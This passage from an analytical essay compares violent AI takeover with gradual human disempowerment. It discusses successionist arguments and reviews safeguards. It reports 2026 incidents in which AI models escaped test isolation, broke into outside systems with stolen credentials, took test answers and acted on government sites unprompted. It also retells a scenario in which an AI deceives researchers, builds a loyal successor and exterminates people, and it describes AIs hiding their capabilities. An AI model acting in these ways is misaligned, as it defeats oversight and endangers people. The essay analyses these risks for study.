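- **Further-loss views:** extinction is also bad because of what never happens afterwards, such as future happy lives, scientific discoveries and works of art.
- **Pro-extinctionist views:** the state of being extinct would be better than carrying on, for example because it would end human suffering or the damage people do to nature. Most people who hold this view still oppose killing anyone to get there.

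Torres illustrates the difference with a disaster that kills more and more people over a week. On all three views, the disaster generally gets worse with every death. When the last person dies, equivalence theorists think it stops getting worse, further-loss theorists think it suddenly becomes much worse, and pro-extinctionists think the situation improves.

On an equivalence view, the total harm of human extinction is the suffering and early deaths involved, and the value of the lost future doesn't count. If people died out peacefully, without suffering or early deaths, nothing bad would have happened. How bad extinction is therefore depends entirely on violence, or at least on the harm that violence does.

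On a further-loss view, the total is H + L, and L can be enormous. Torres reports an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years. Even if each of those lost lives counted for only a thousandth as much as the death of someone alive today, the lost future would outweigh the deaths of eight billion people by about 60 to one. Extinction without any early deaths would then be more than 98 per cent as bad as extinction by mass murder.

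Some further-loss views don't involve adding up lives. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought humans were the only known creatures able to take moral responsibility for their actions, so the moral universe would disappear without them. Others, much like Adams, point to projects that span generations. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

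Torres favours an equivalence view, with some qualifications. Torres doubts that AI will cause extinction but still thinks people have strong reasons to prevent it, because the suffering would be greater than anyone can imagine. People who knew the end was coming would also lose the comfort of telling one another that it wasn't the end of the world.

Equivalence views give less reason to dismiss a non-violent loss of control than they first appear to. On these views, the loss that follows extinction doesn't matter because nobody is left to suffer it. After a non-violent loss of control, billions of people might still be alive, and generations of their descendants might follow for thousands of years. If having no say in the future is bad for them, the harm grows with every generation. To call this outcome harmless, an equivalence theorist has to argue that having no say isn't bad for the people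 who live that way.

### Control that humanity never had

Premise 2 faces a historical objection. Nobody chose the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution for humanity as a whole. They came from millions of separate decisions, along with wars, competition and luck, and the people who lived through them could not have stopped them. If humanity has never controlled its future, it seems odd to worry that AI will take control away.

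The premise only requires influence, though, and humanity can have influence without acting as a single agent. Even one tyrant's whims count as human influence in Bales's sense. Farming spread because farmers kept choosing to farm when they could have refused, whereas human refusal wouldn't matter if AIs made all the choices.

Humanity's potential also includes what people could do, even if they have never done it. Countries have occasionally acted together, as in 1987, when they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Humanity might get much better at this over the next thousand years, but it would never get the chance if people had lost all influence.

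The objection does lower the stakes. The fair comparison is with the future people would probably have made, which might have been muddled and aimless, rather than with a perfect future they were unlikely to reach. If they would have achieved only a fifth of what was possible, losing control means losing that fifth and any chance of doing better.

### AIs as heirs

The strongest doubts are about premise 4. Whether AIs could carry on humanity's potential depends partly on who counts as human. Bostrom and Ord define humanity broadly, and Torres warns that such definitions can hide disagreement. Two people could agree that human extinction must never happen while one of them worked to replace *Homo sapiens* with machines. Under such a definition, an AI that killed every *Homo sapiens* might have committed genocide without causing human extinction.

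In the Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs deserve to be treated as family and that people should free their "artificial descendants" to choose what they will become. His main point is that human-level AIs would be "literally our descendants" and not rival aliens, a claim that *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes in order to criticise. Hanson thinks fighting such AIs would be a huge evolutionary mistake, because natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very different ones.

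The appeal to evolution is weak. Those instincts evolved because children carry their parents' genes, and AIs do not carry human genes. Even if natural selection favoured helping AIs, that would not make helping them right, since natural selection has also favoured cruelty.

Hanson's comparison between generations is more powerful. Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, reconstructs it roughly as follows. People fear AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more violent and to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson rejects both expectations. He expects companies to design AIs to fit into jobs and social roles that humans have held, and laws to restrain AIs as they restrain people. He also expects human values to keep changing even without AI. They have already changed enormously, mostly because of competition, technology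 and chance, and people ten generations from now may have values that would horrify anyone alive today. If so, singling out AIs is simple prejudice against outsiders. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, says Hanson treats fear of AI as part of a wider fear of the future and its changing values.

Carlsmith replies that Hanson is too quick to infer what AIs will value from how they are trained. An AI could do a human job very well without caring about what humans care about. Carlsmith also argues that laws may not protect people once AIs hold most of the power to enforce them.

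The other reply is that even if human values will drift until the future seems worthless by present standards, this gives anyone who cares about the future a reason to influence human values as well, and no reason to stop worrying about AI. Hanson asks whether people today are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force Greek values on them. They are, but Carlsmith points out that almost anyone would be glad of whatever process gave them their own values, including the members of a civilisation created to maximise suffering.

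A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after careful thought, would be glad that values changed. Aristotle defended slavery. If he could have been persuaded that slavery was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. That kind of change is progress, but Hanson denies that reasoning has been the main cause of changes in values. On Hanson's account, the Greeks might be horrified even after hearing all the arguments, which weakens the case for welcoming another such change.

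Carlsmith still finds something uncomfortable in trying to control the values of people who don't exist yet, and thinks that trying to control the values of AIs should cause similar discomfort. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, Hanson has argued elsewhere that cultural drift could eventually do catastrophic harm to human well-being. That makes it odd to cite drift as a reason to be relaxed about AI.

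In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson says descendants are more worth supporting if they inherit more from their ancestors, need more support, do less harm to other descendants and are more likely to spread widely. Hanson expects advanced AIs to do well by this standard because they are already absorbing as much of human culture as they can. Hanson also regards DNA as only a temporary way of passing on traits.

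The list rules out more than Hanson may intend. Human children are descendants too, so AIs that killed them or let them starve would do badly on the third criterion. A successionist who relied on it could welcome AIs that lived alongside people or outlasted them, but not AIs that displaced them.

The list also leaves out whether the AI heirs can experience anything. An AI with no inner life could inherit human culture and spread across the galaxy without harming anyone. The EA Forum entry on dystopias quotes a description of such a future as "an uninhabited society", and Bostrom has called it a Disneyland with no children. Nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness in AI, so people who handed the future to AIs now would risk creating a future that nobody experiences.

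### Power gained lawfully

Matthew Barnett thinks how AIs gain power makes a large moral difference. He considers a violent seizure morally bad, but expects a willing transfer through law and trade to be good, or at least neutral. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he also says that preferring human values to AI values is "largely arbitrary" from an impartial point of view. He would give AIs some control over the future, as parents do with children who don't share their exact values.

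The comparison with children fails if AIs end up with nearly all the control, because they might never give it back. Each human generation grows old and hands control to the next, so everyone who lives long enough gets a turn.

Lawful trade probably also affects people who never agreed to it. Suppose people sell 2 per cent of their remaining property to AIs every year and spend the money. After a century they own about 13 per cent of what they started with, and after two centuries less than 2 per cent. Every sale was voluntary, but most of the people living with the result were born after most of the sales. Descendants can also lose out when a human family sells its land, but in that case other humans own the land.

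Bales considers when power exercised without force amounts to domination. A good basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because the coach uses it for their benefit. It is harder to say whether an AI dominates people it hires for its own purposes. On a strict standard, which Bales accepts, it does if it has power over them and doesn't use that power for their sake, even if they end up better off. On a looser standard, it doesn't dominate them as long as they benefit. Under the strict standard, most human employers might also dominate their workers, which is a reason to hesitate before applying it to AIs.

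Even if Barnett is right that lawful gains wrong nobody, the result could still be an existential catastrophe, just as an asteroid impact could be one without wronging anybody. The four premises are about how much value the future loses, not whether anyone broke a law or violated a right. Moral theories that focus on what people owe one another use a different standard. Torres cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that on one such theory, extinction would not be wrong if the people alive at the time had agreed to everything it did to them.

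Barnett accepts that it would be bad if lawful purchases left large numbers of people to die in poverty. He expects AI to create so much wealth that dividends, welfare, charity and jobs such as childcare would easily support everyone. His objection to the second route to catastrophe is therefore a prediction, unlike his objections to the four premises, which are value judgments.

### Five cases

The table applies the equivalence and further-loss views to five outcomes. Torres writes only about extinction, so the entries for outcomes in which people survive extend Torres's reasoning.

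| Outcome | If only harm to people counts | If the lost future counts too |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone in a week | Extremely bad | Worse still |
| A long war leaves a powerless remnant | Extremely bad | Close to extinction if the remnant can never recover |
| People live comfortably for ever with no influence | Bad only if powerlessness harms them | Depends on what humanity's potential includes |
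| Humanity dwindles by choice | Not bad if the choice is free and nobody suffers | Very bad, unless worthy heirs remain |
| AIs do what people would want on reflection | Probably not bad | Not a catastrophe, unless people need to govern themselves |

**Everyone killed in a week.** This is the only case that nearly everybody condemns, but equivalence theorists could disagree about a version in which the AI kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. The only possible harm would then be death itself, and Epicurus thought that death cannot harm the person who dies. Someone who accepted both his view and an equivalence view would have to conclude that nothing bad had happened. Most people would find that hard to believe, which counts against holding both views.

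**A long war that leaves a powerless remnant.** Suppose the war kills six billion people and two billion survive. Fewer people die than in the first case, but the survivors' descendants may suffer for centuries. If the population stayed the same and people lived 75 years on average, another eight billion would be born under AI rule over 300 years. An equivalence theorist could therefore judge this outcome worse than extinction.

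A further-loss theorist cares most about whether the survivors can ever recover. Parfit's comparison of nuclear wars depends on the surviving one per cent being able to rebuild. If AIs never let them rebuild, most of the future is lost when the war ends, even though humanity is still alive.

**Comfortable people with no influence.** Further-loss theorists disagree about this case. If people lived happily on Earth for another ten million years, in the numbers Sagan assumed, all 500 trillion future lives would still be lived. Someone who counted only good human lives on Earth would therefore find no loss. There is a loss, however, if humanity's potential also includes settling other planets, becoming something greater than human, or running its own affairs. On Jonas's view, people could still take moral responsibility, but they would have very little to be responsible for.

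The people themselves might not mind, which would make their world what the EA Forum entry, following Ord, calls a desired dystopia. Their contentment would be weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong, because AIs that shaped the culture would also have shaped what people wanted. But every culture shapes what its members want, and nobody concludes from this that all human contentment is worthless. It would help to know whether people would still be content if they understood how they had ended up there.

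**Voluntary extinction.** Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, by argument alone, that having children is wrong. The last people die about 120 years later. Equivalence theorists would have no objection if the arguments were good and nobody was pressured, but it would be hard to tell good arguments from skilful manipulation by a far more intelligent system. The last generation might also be lonely and miserable. The philosopher David Benatar, who believes that being born is always a harm, allows that creating a few more people might be justified to make extinction easier on the last generation.

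A partial fall in births would take much longer. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be about half the size of the one before. After 18 generations, or more than 500 years, a population of eight billion would fall below 40,000, the highest estimate Torres gives for the smallest population that can sustain itself. Each of those generations could choose to have more children, so the loss would not become permanent until very late. It would become permanent sooner if AIs took over the land and resources that a recovering population would need.

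If AIs do what people would want on reflection, premise 4 is false, because the AIs realise humanity's potential. If, on reflection, people would want to govern themselves, the AIs would have to give back at least some of their power. If people would be happy to leave the decisions to AIs, it is hard to say that they have lost anything they would miss. Either way, the outcome is not a catastrophe by the standards people would accept on reflection.

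An article in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, similarly defends handing control to AIs that try to do what is good, even if people would want something else. It argues that the harm of excluding humans from decisions is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits, because the future could contain billions of times more sentient beings than there are humans. It adds that the AIs would not need to be perfect, because a future run by people is likely to fall far short of what is possible.

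People would have to decide whether to hand over control before they knew if the AIs they had built were good or bad. Suppose a future run by people would be worth 20, one run by good AIs 100, and one run by bad AIs nothing. A permanent handover is then better than permanent human rule if the chance that the AIs are good is above 20 per cent. But people could also wait. Suppose the chance is 50 per cent now, and another generation of research would raise it to 90 per cent but lose a hundredth of the future's value. Waiting then has an expected value of about 89, compared with 50 for handing over at once. Waiting makes sense only if people can keep control in the meantime and nobody else hands it over first.

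Forethought also suggests a compromise in which present-day human values would govern the region of space around Earth, while AIs used more distant regions to create as much value as possible. This resembles Bales's example of a flourishing Earth in a galaxy that AIs run. Bales thinks that whether people should regret such an arrangement depends partly on whether the AIs build something morally good with their share. It also depends on how much good people ought to aim for. Earth may be all they need if it is enough for them to live well. But if vast resources ought to go towards doing good, even a happy Earth could do little to make up for AIs wasting the rest of the galaxy.

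## Which path is easier to notice, resist and reverse

How much people should fear losing control to AI also depends on whether they could stop it. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the slow, quiet path. A CBS News report of 19 October, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (Raviv, 2026), brought the idea to a wider audience, and its headline called the scenario possibly the hardest to stop. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, told CBS that solving it would take "a whole-of-society approach", according to Futurism's *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026).

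A danger can be hard to stop because people notice it too late, or because they notice it and still fail to act. The table compares the two paths on five points that affect either how soon people notice or whether they act.

| | Violent path | Quiet path |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear alarm** | Likely if weak or careless AIs misbehave first, but a capable AI might wait | Many small changes, most of them welcome |
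| **Identifiable opponent** | Usually, once an attack begins | None, though some people profit |
| **Reason to act together** | Strong during an attack, weak before it | Weak, because each user gains by carrying on |
| **Time available** | Possibly days | Probably years, but many may pass before anyone worries |
| **Is it enough to align each AI with its user?** | Mostly, unless users order the violence | Disputed |

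### Warning shots

A warning shot is a limited AI accident or attack that alerts people before a larger one. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, is optimistic for a related reason. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he thinks the underlying risk of catastrophe is "actually pretty high", but that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe.

If that is right, a large, obvious danger could be less likely to end in disaster than a smaller one. Suppose one danger would have a 60 per cent chance of destroying humanity if nobody acted, but there is a 90 per cent chance that people rally and stop it. The remaining risk is 6 per cent. If a second danger starts at 20 per cent and the chance that people stop it is 50 per cent, the remaining risk is 10 per cent. But people respond to the risk they can see, so Pichai's argument is little reassurance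 about a path on which life seems to be improving.

The violent path might not give a warning either. An AI that wanted to take over but knew it was still too weak would do best to behave well until it was strong enough. In Mohseni's model, capable AIs also hide their ability from people who would halt them. Warnings would therefore come mainly from systems that are both misaligned and rash. Suppose five generations of AI come before the first that could win a war, and each has a 30 per cent chance of doing something alarming. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one warning is 83 per cent. If all five behave alike because developers trained them in much the same way, it could be as low as 30 per cent.

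The quiet path could also bring shocks, such as the sudden failure of a bank that AI runs, but people would probably see this as a problem with banks rather than with AI. AI companies' own rules also focus on sudden events. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "from a single incident". If AI cut wages by $100 billion over ten years, the loss would not count, because it would be neither a single incident nor damage to property. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's other set of rules, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently.

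### Opponents and allies

In a violent takeover, people have an attacker to fight. When control is lost without violence, the people who would have to resist are also the ones who buy and enjoy AI products. Anyone who wanted to resist would have to argue with employers, friends and voters, most of whom would have sensible reasons for what they were doing.

The lack of an enemy also has an advantage, since there is no hostile AI studying each new safeguard to find a way around it. Companies that profit from automation can still plan and lobby against limits. How much this matters probably depends on how many such companies there are and what else they could sell. Countries were able to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer partly because only a few companies made them, and those companies could sell substitutes. Fossil fuels are much harder to give up, and the world burns far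 more of them than it did in 1992, when governments signed the UN's climate convention. AI looks more like fossil fuels in this respect, since nearly every industry has a use for it.

Even people who agree about the danger may not act on it. Suppose each of ten countries can gain 2 points by handing most of its government to AI, but with each handover, all ten countries lose 0.5 points each, because it puts pressure on the others and weakens human influence everywhere. A country that acts alone gains 1.5. If all ten do it, each gains 2 and loses 5, leaving it 3 points worse off than before. If only one country then went back to human officials, it would lose another 1.5.

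An attack on all ten countries would change this calculation, because each would be defending itself as well as the others. But they would have that reason to cooperate only once people believed an attack was coming. Until then, the race to build more powerful AI is much like the race to use it. In both, each company or country gains from moving ahead, while everyone shares the risk.

Still, slowing the race to build more capable AI would require agreement from fewer parties than limiting its use. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and a few governments could regulate them. Limits on use would have to bind millions of businesses, and any that broke the rules could undercut the rest. This is perhaps the best reason to think the non-violent path is harder to stop. The argument is weaker for governments than for businesses, because a country that kept human judges would bear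 most of the drawbacks itself and would not need its neighbours to do the same.

### The time that remains

The best case for the other side is that slow change gives people time to correct mistakes, and countries can try different rules and compare the results. Britain's Factory Act of 1833, for example, barred children under nine from most textile mills and created inspectors to enforce the ban. Reformers had no enemy to defeat and no single disaster to point to, mill owners complained about foreign competition, and most of the families concerned could not vote. Parliament still acted after inquiries collected evidence of what the work did to children, and later laws went further.

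The example is encouraging, but the economy of 1833 still needed those children to grow up to be workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that this kind of need will disappear.

A long process doesn't guarantee much time to act. The useful time runs from when people recognise the danger to when they can no longer reverse it. For example, if a quiet path takes 15 years to become irreversible, people recognise the danger after 11 years, and new laws and treaties take six years, the response comes two years too late. If a violent path takes only two years, but an accident after two months alerts everyone and effective measures take a year, people have ten months to spare.

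A gradual loss of control might also take about five to ten years, if AI keeps improving quickly. People could lose the ability to reverse it well before they suffered any obvious harm. For instance, if making robots for every physical job takes longer than automating decisions, companies would still need human workers for some years after humans had lost any real influence over decisions.

Dependence on AI is easy to reverse at first and becomes harder to reverse as skills and equipment disappear. A country can end even a deep dependence quickly, as Germany did with Russian gas. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's gas in 2021, after decades in which the trade had grown despite warnings from allies. When Russia cut its deliveries after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Germany replaced them within months, at great expense. But it took a war to make Germany do this, and other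 countries had gas to sell. A hospital that wanted to stop using AI would need doctors who could work without it, and if nobody had trained any for 20 years, the hospital could not find them in time, whatever it paid.

A violent loss of control is harder to reverse because deaths are permanent and a superintelligence that had won a war would presumably prevent anyone from starting another. A war that people won might have the opposite effect, because the survivors would have much more reason to keep tight control over AI than people who had gradually lost some control without violence and felt fine.

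### Would aligned AIs be enough?

If every AI did what its user wanted, no AI would attack people on its own initiative. Users could still order violence, but people know a lot about deterring one another. After *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, an online discussion focused mainly on whether this kind of alignment would also prevent non-violent loss of control.

One participant argued that it would, at least if the AIs were corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and act as part of the person they serve. Such an AI would be like artificial legs, whose owner decides where to walk, while an independent AI is more like a sedan chair, whose bearers do the walking. On this view, people with corrigible AIs would become more capable themselves, so nobody could replace them. The participant conceded that corrigibility is still an idea rather than a technical plan.

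A co-author of the paper replied that even fully aligned personal representatives might not solve problems that need collective action, but was not certain. In the co-author's view, this depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had an AGI as its diplomat, the diplomats might find a settlement that human negotiators would have missed. But each might also try to commit to a threat before the others could, or turn down a power-sharing deal because it could foresee how the deal would weaken its own side years later.

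The co-author also offered an analogy in which monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely defend their interests, while other people in the city care only about growth. The representatives can't always earn money as freely as people without monkeys to look after, so they slowly become few and weak. Companies and governments keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Even monkeys with savings in an index fund eventually have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

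The analogy depends on how much the representatives lose by looking after the monkeys. Suppose AIs that serve people start with 90 per cent of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 9 per cent a year while the wealth of AIs that serve nobody grows by 10 per cent. The share held by AIs that serve people would take about 240 years to fall below half. If the rates were 10 and 20 per cent, it would take about 25 years. People would have generations to pass a tax that cancelled the difference in growth rates in the first case, but perhaps only one generation in the second.

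Another plan is to align AI first and then ask it how to keep humans in control. This could work, and it fits Davidson's expectation that truthful AI advisers would warn leaders who were about to lose power. But companies would be deploying AI throughout the economy in the meantime, and if they had already taken irreversible steps, even excellent advice would come too late. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the two problems would come one after the other, because people who want their own country to win the AI race are already making alignment harder.

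A reader then asked how researchers should divide their effort between gradual disempowerment and the "treacherous turn", in which an AI that has pretended to be cooperative suddenly attacks. The reader was sceptical about work on gradual disempowerment, arguing that if millions of people would fail to stop it even as they saw it happening, a tiny group of researchers could hardly stop it in advance, any more than a few people with a modest budget in 1990 could have prevented the fake news of 2020. The co-author answered that work on treacherous turns still needs more money, that work on gradual disempowerment has fewer projects ready to start, and that the two may need different skills. Aligned AIs might also begin to work on the problem of disempowerment for the people they serve.

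That reply leaves the reader's challenge mostly unanswered. But the reader overlooked one advantage of acting early. Fewer people stand to lose a fortune from it now, so a tax on AI companies, for example, would be easier to pass than when the companies are much bigger.

### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested the claim about alarms. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta had a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models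 Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

OpenAI's models had gone further during internal tests with reduced safeguards, getting past the controls meant to isolate them and breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had instructed them to attack that company. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, and took the answers to a test.

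In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards: that incident, and early evidence that a forthcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

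OpenAI paused training a second time on 20 September, after a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*). During the pause, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. In one case, agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Two days after that report, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

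None of these incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, but within days or weeks they had interrupted work at one of the world's leading AI companies. They also changed what people in the industry were willing to discuss. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival companies before the September pause. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) found that people outside the laboratories were increasingly hearing researchers' warnings as a safety alarm.

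Governments did much less. The presidents of the United States and China agreed in September to share information about the dangers of AI. But Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that those who wanted to do so "want to stop our progress because we're leading China", Condon reports. A warning shot can evidently unite people against a rival country as well as against a shared danger.

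No slow trend drew a response of this kind. The fall in computer science enrolment produced news stories but no emergency measures. Deezer does limit AI-made music, but that is one company's policy. The CBS report prompted further coverage, including EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), which cites an MIT study of more than 20 companies where employees were moving into supervisory roles, and describes a broad loss of human influence as a possible future, "not a measured outcome". In September, *On Reverse Alignment* (Scully, 2026) announced a programme to redesign institutions for the age of AI, with a founding coalition of 27 experts. The programme's first steps were a jointly written paper and an invitation to suggest ideas.

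The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody has shown that people have lost much control by adopting AI so far, and it is unsurprising that an unproven trend has not caused an emergency. People might respond just as firmly to clear evidence of harm from adoption. But someone would first have to collect that evidence, whereas the evidence of the break-in was already in the victims' computer logs.

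OpenAI could stop its own training runs without asking anyone, and it stopped only training and internal use, not the products its customers relied on. No company or government could have paused the automation of office work in the same way. If a model that already ran hospitals and payment systems had misbehaved in September, pausing it for 11 days would itself have been a disaster. The incidents therefore show how people respond to an acute danger while they can still live without the AI.

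### How a quiet path can end in force

Dependence on AI weakens people in any later conflict, even if nobody is planning one. In the bargaining model, each side can hold out for whatever it would expect to get from war. If a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and humanity has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it can insist on 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the total. If years of automation then reduce its chance to 10 per cent, it can insist on only 0.08. The AIs could then demand the other 40 percentage points, and people would do better to agree than to fight.

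People who saw this coming might go to war rather than wait. In the earlier example with several rounds of bargaining, suppose humanity's chance of winning is 0.6 in the first round and 0.1 after that. If four rounds remain, war at once is worth 0.48 × 4 = 1.92 to humanity. Peace is worth at most 1 for the first round and 0.28 for each of the other three, or 1.84 in total. War is slightly better in this case, but peace would be better with only three rounds left. So a quiet path could lead people to start a war, if they notice in time to win and care about the distant future. If they notice late, they may still rebel, with little chance of success. If they never notice, whoever commands the machines can use force whenever people get in the way.

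In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, researchers at a leading American company find evidence that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned and has been deceiving them. Someone leaks the news, causing a public outcry, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the system. A Chinese rival is only about two months behind, and in the "race" ending, one of the scenario's two, the committee keeps using it.

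Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 advises the government so well that officials come to rely on it for almost everything. People lose their jobs, but Agent-5 manages the change skilfully enough that most don't mind. It uses the arms race with China to justify building large numbers of robots. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace treaty, under which both countries hand power to a jointly designed AI that is supposed to enforce the agreement, and the public celebrates. In 2030, once the robot economy no longer needs people and has begun to run out of room, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

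People give up control through advice, trade and a popular treaty before anyone dies, so most of this path is quiet even though its ending is extremely violent. The AI never has to fight a real war, because by then nobody is able to resist. People in the story get a clear warning shot, with documents, but competition leads them to ignore it. In the other ending, the committee responds to the same warning by voting to slow down, which leads to a completely different future.

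The scenario is fiction, and a stronger side doesn't have to use its strength. But the scenario makes it harder to treat the two paths as alternatives, so even someone who worries only about violence has a reason to care how dependent people become on AI.

### Safeguards for each path

Most existing safeguards deal with sudden danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and training without live internet access. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before they continue it. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company admits that it can't yet make such arguments as rigorous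 for AI as they are in those industries.

OpenAI's kill switch did not work when a model escaped containment in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Even a perfect switch stops only the systems connected to it, so if an AI had copied itself to somebody else's computers, those copies would keep running. Public reports of incidents help other companies check for the same weakness before their own models find it.

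None of this would do much about disempowerment through adoption. An AI that passed every safety test could still replace its users, probably faster, since people would trust it more. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests other measures: a progressive tax on income from AI, paid out to people; human oversight of important decisions; limits on what AIs may own; and faster, more representative forms of democracy. It also suggests AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at the speed of other AIs.

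Each of these has an obvious weakness. An AI that couldn't own property might pay a person to own it instead. Human overseers who don't understand a decision can only approve it or delay it, and their employers will notice the delays. Taxes on AI are most effective if other countries have them too. Broad ownership looks more robust, because people who hold shares in AI companies keep an income when they lose their jobs, and can vote at shareholders' meetings as well as in elections. But they can also sell their shares, so the scheme might have to forbid sales.

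Tracking human influence could provide the warning that a non-violent loss of control otherwise lacks. Governments already publish monthly figures for jobs and prices. They could also track the share of income that goes to people who don't own much, or how often officials overrule an AI's advice and what happens when they do. A law could require a tax or a public inquiry if a measure fell below a set threshold, without anyone having to prove that a crisis had begun. Companies would try to sway the statistics, and influence is too vague for any single number to capture, but even a rough measure would be better than waiting for an incident that might never come.

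Some precautions would help on both paths. For example, a power company could run without AI for one week a year as a drill. This would maintain human skills, show the government how dependent the company had become, and make the consequences of a shutdown order more bearable. It would also improve people's position in a conflict with AI. If such drills kept humanity's chance of winning at 40 per cent instead of 10, humanity could insist on a share of 0.32 instead of 0.08 in the example above.

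## How likely and how deadly each path is

The danger of each path to a loss of control depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be. How bad it would be depends on how many people die and how much of its long-term potential humanity loses. Two paths can be equal on one of these measures and differ widely on the other.

In an example with invented figures, a violent path and a quiet path each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, and each would destroy 90 per cent of the value of humanity's future. The violent path would kill half of the eight billion people alive, and the quiet path would kill a tenth.

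| | Violent path | Quiet path |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of happening** | 10% | 10% |
| **Deaths if it happens** | 4 billion | 800 million |
| **Expected deaths** | 400 million | 80 million |
| **Potential lost if it happens** | 90% | 90% |
| **Expected loss of potential** | 9% | 9% |

The two paths are equally dangerous to humanity's future, but the violent one is five times as dangerous to people alive today. For the non-violent path to cause as many expected deaths, it would have to be 50 per cent likely, and it would then be five times as dangerous to humanity's future as the violent one.

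Anyone who cares about both present deaths and the lost future has to decide how much weight to give each. When each lost future life counted a thousandth as much as a present death, the lost future was about 60 times as bad as everyone's death. At that ratio, the violent path in the example is less than 1 per cent worse than the quiet one.

### Estimates of the overall risk

The best-known survey of AI researchers combines extinction and loss of control in one question. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. In 2023 it asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of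 answers ranging from 0 to 70 per cent. Someone who answered 5 per cent could have been thinking of either mass killing or a comfortable life without influence.

Newer estimates cover a variety of outcomes. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a figure from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. In September, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported an estimate by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported another, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave the time frame for that estimate. Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill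 us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, includes two of the highest estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. David Duvenaud gave his estimate in the interview with Wilbin.

| Who and when | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment from AI, with no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16% |
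| Duvenaud, August 2025 | The destruction of almost everything Duvenaud values by 2100 | 70–80% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
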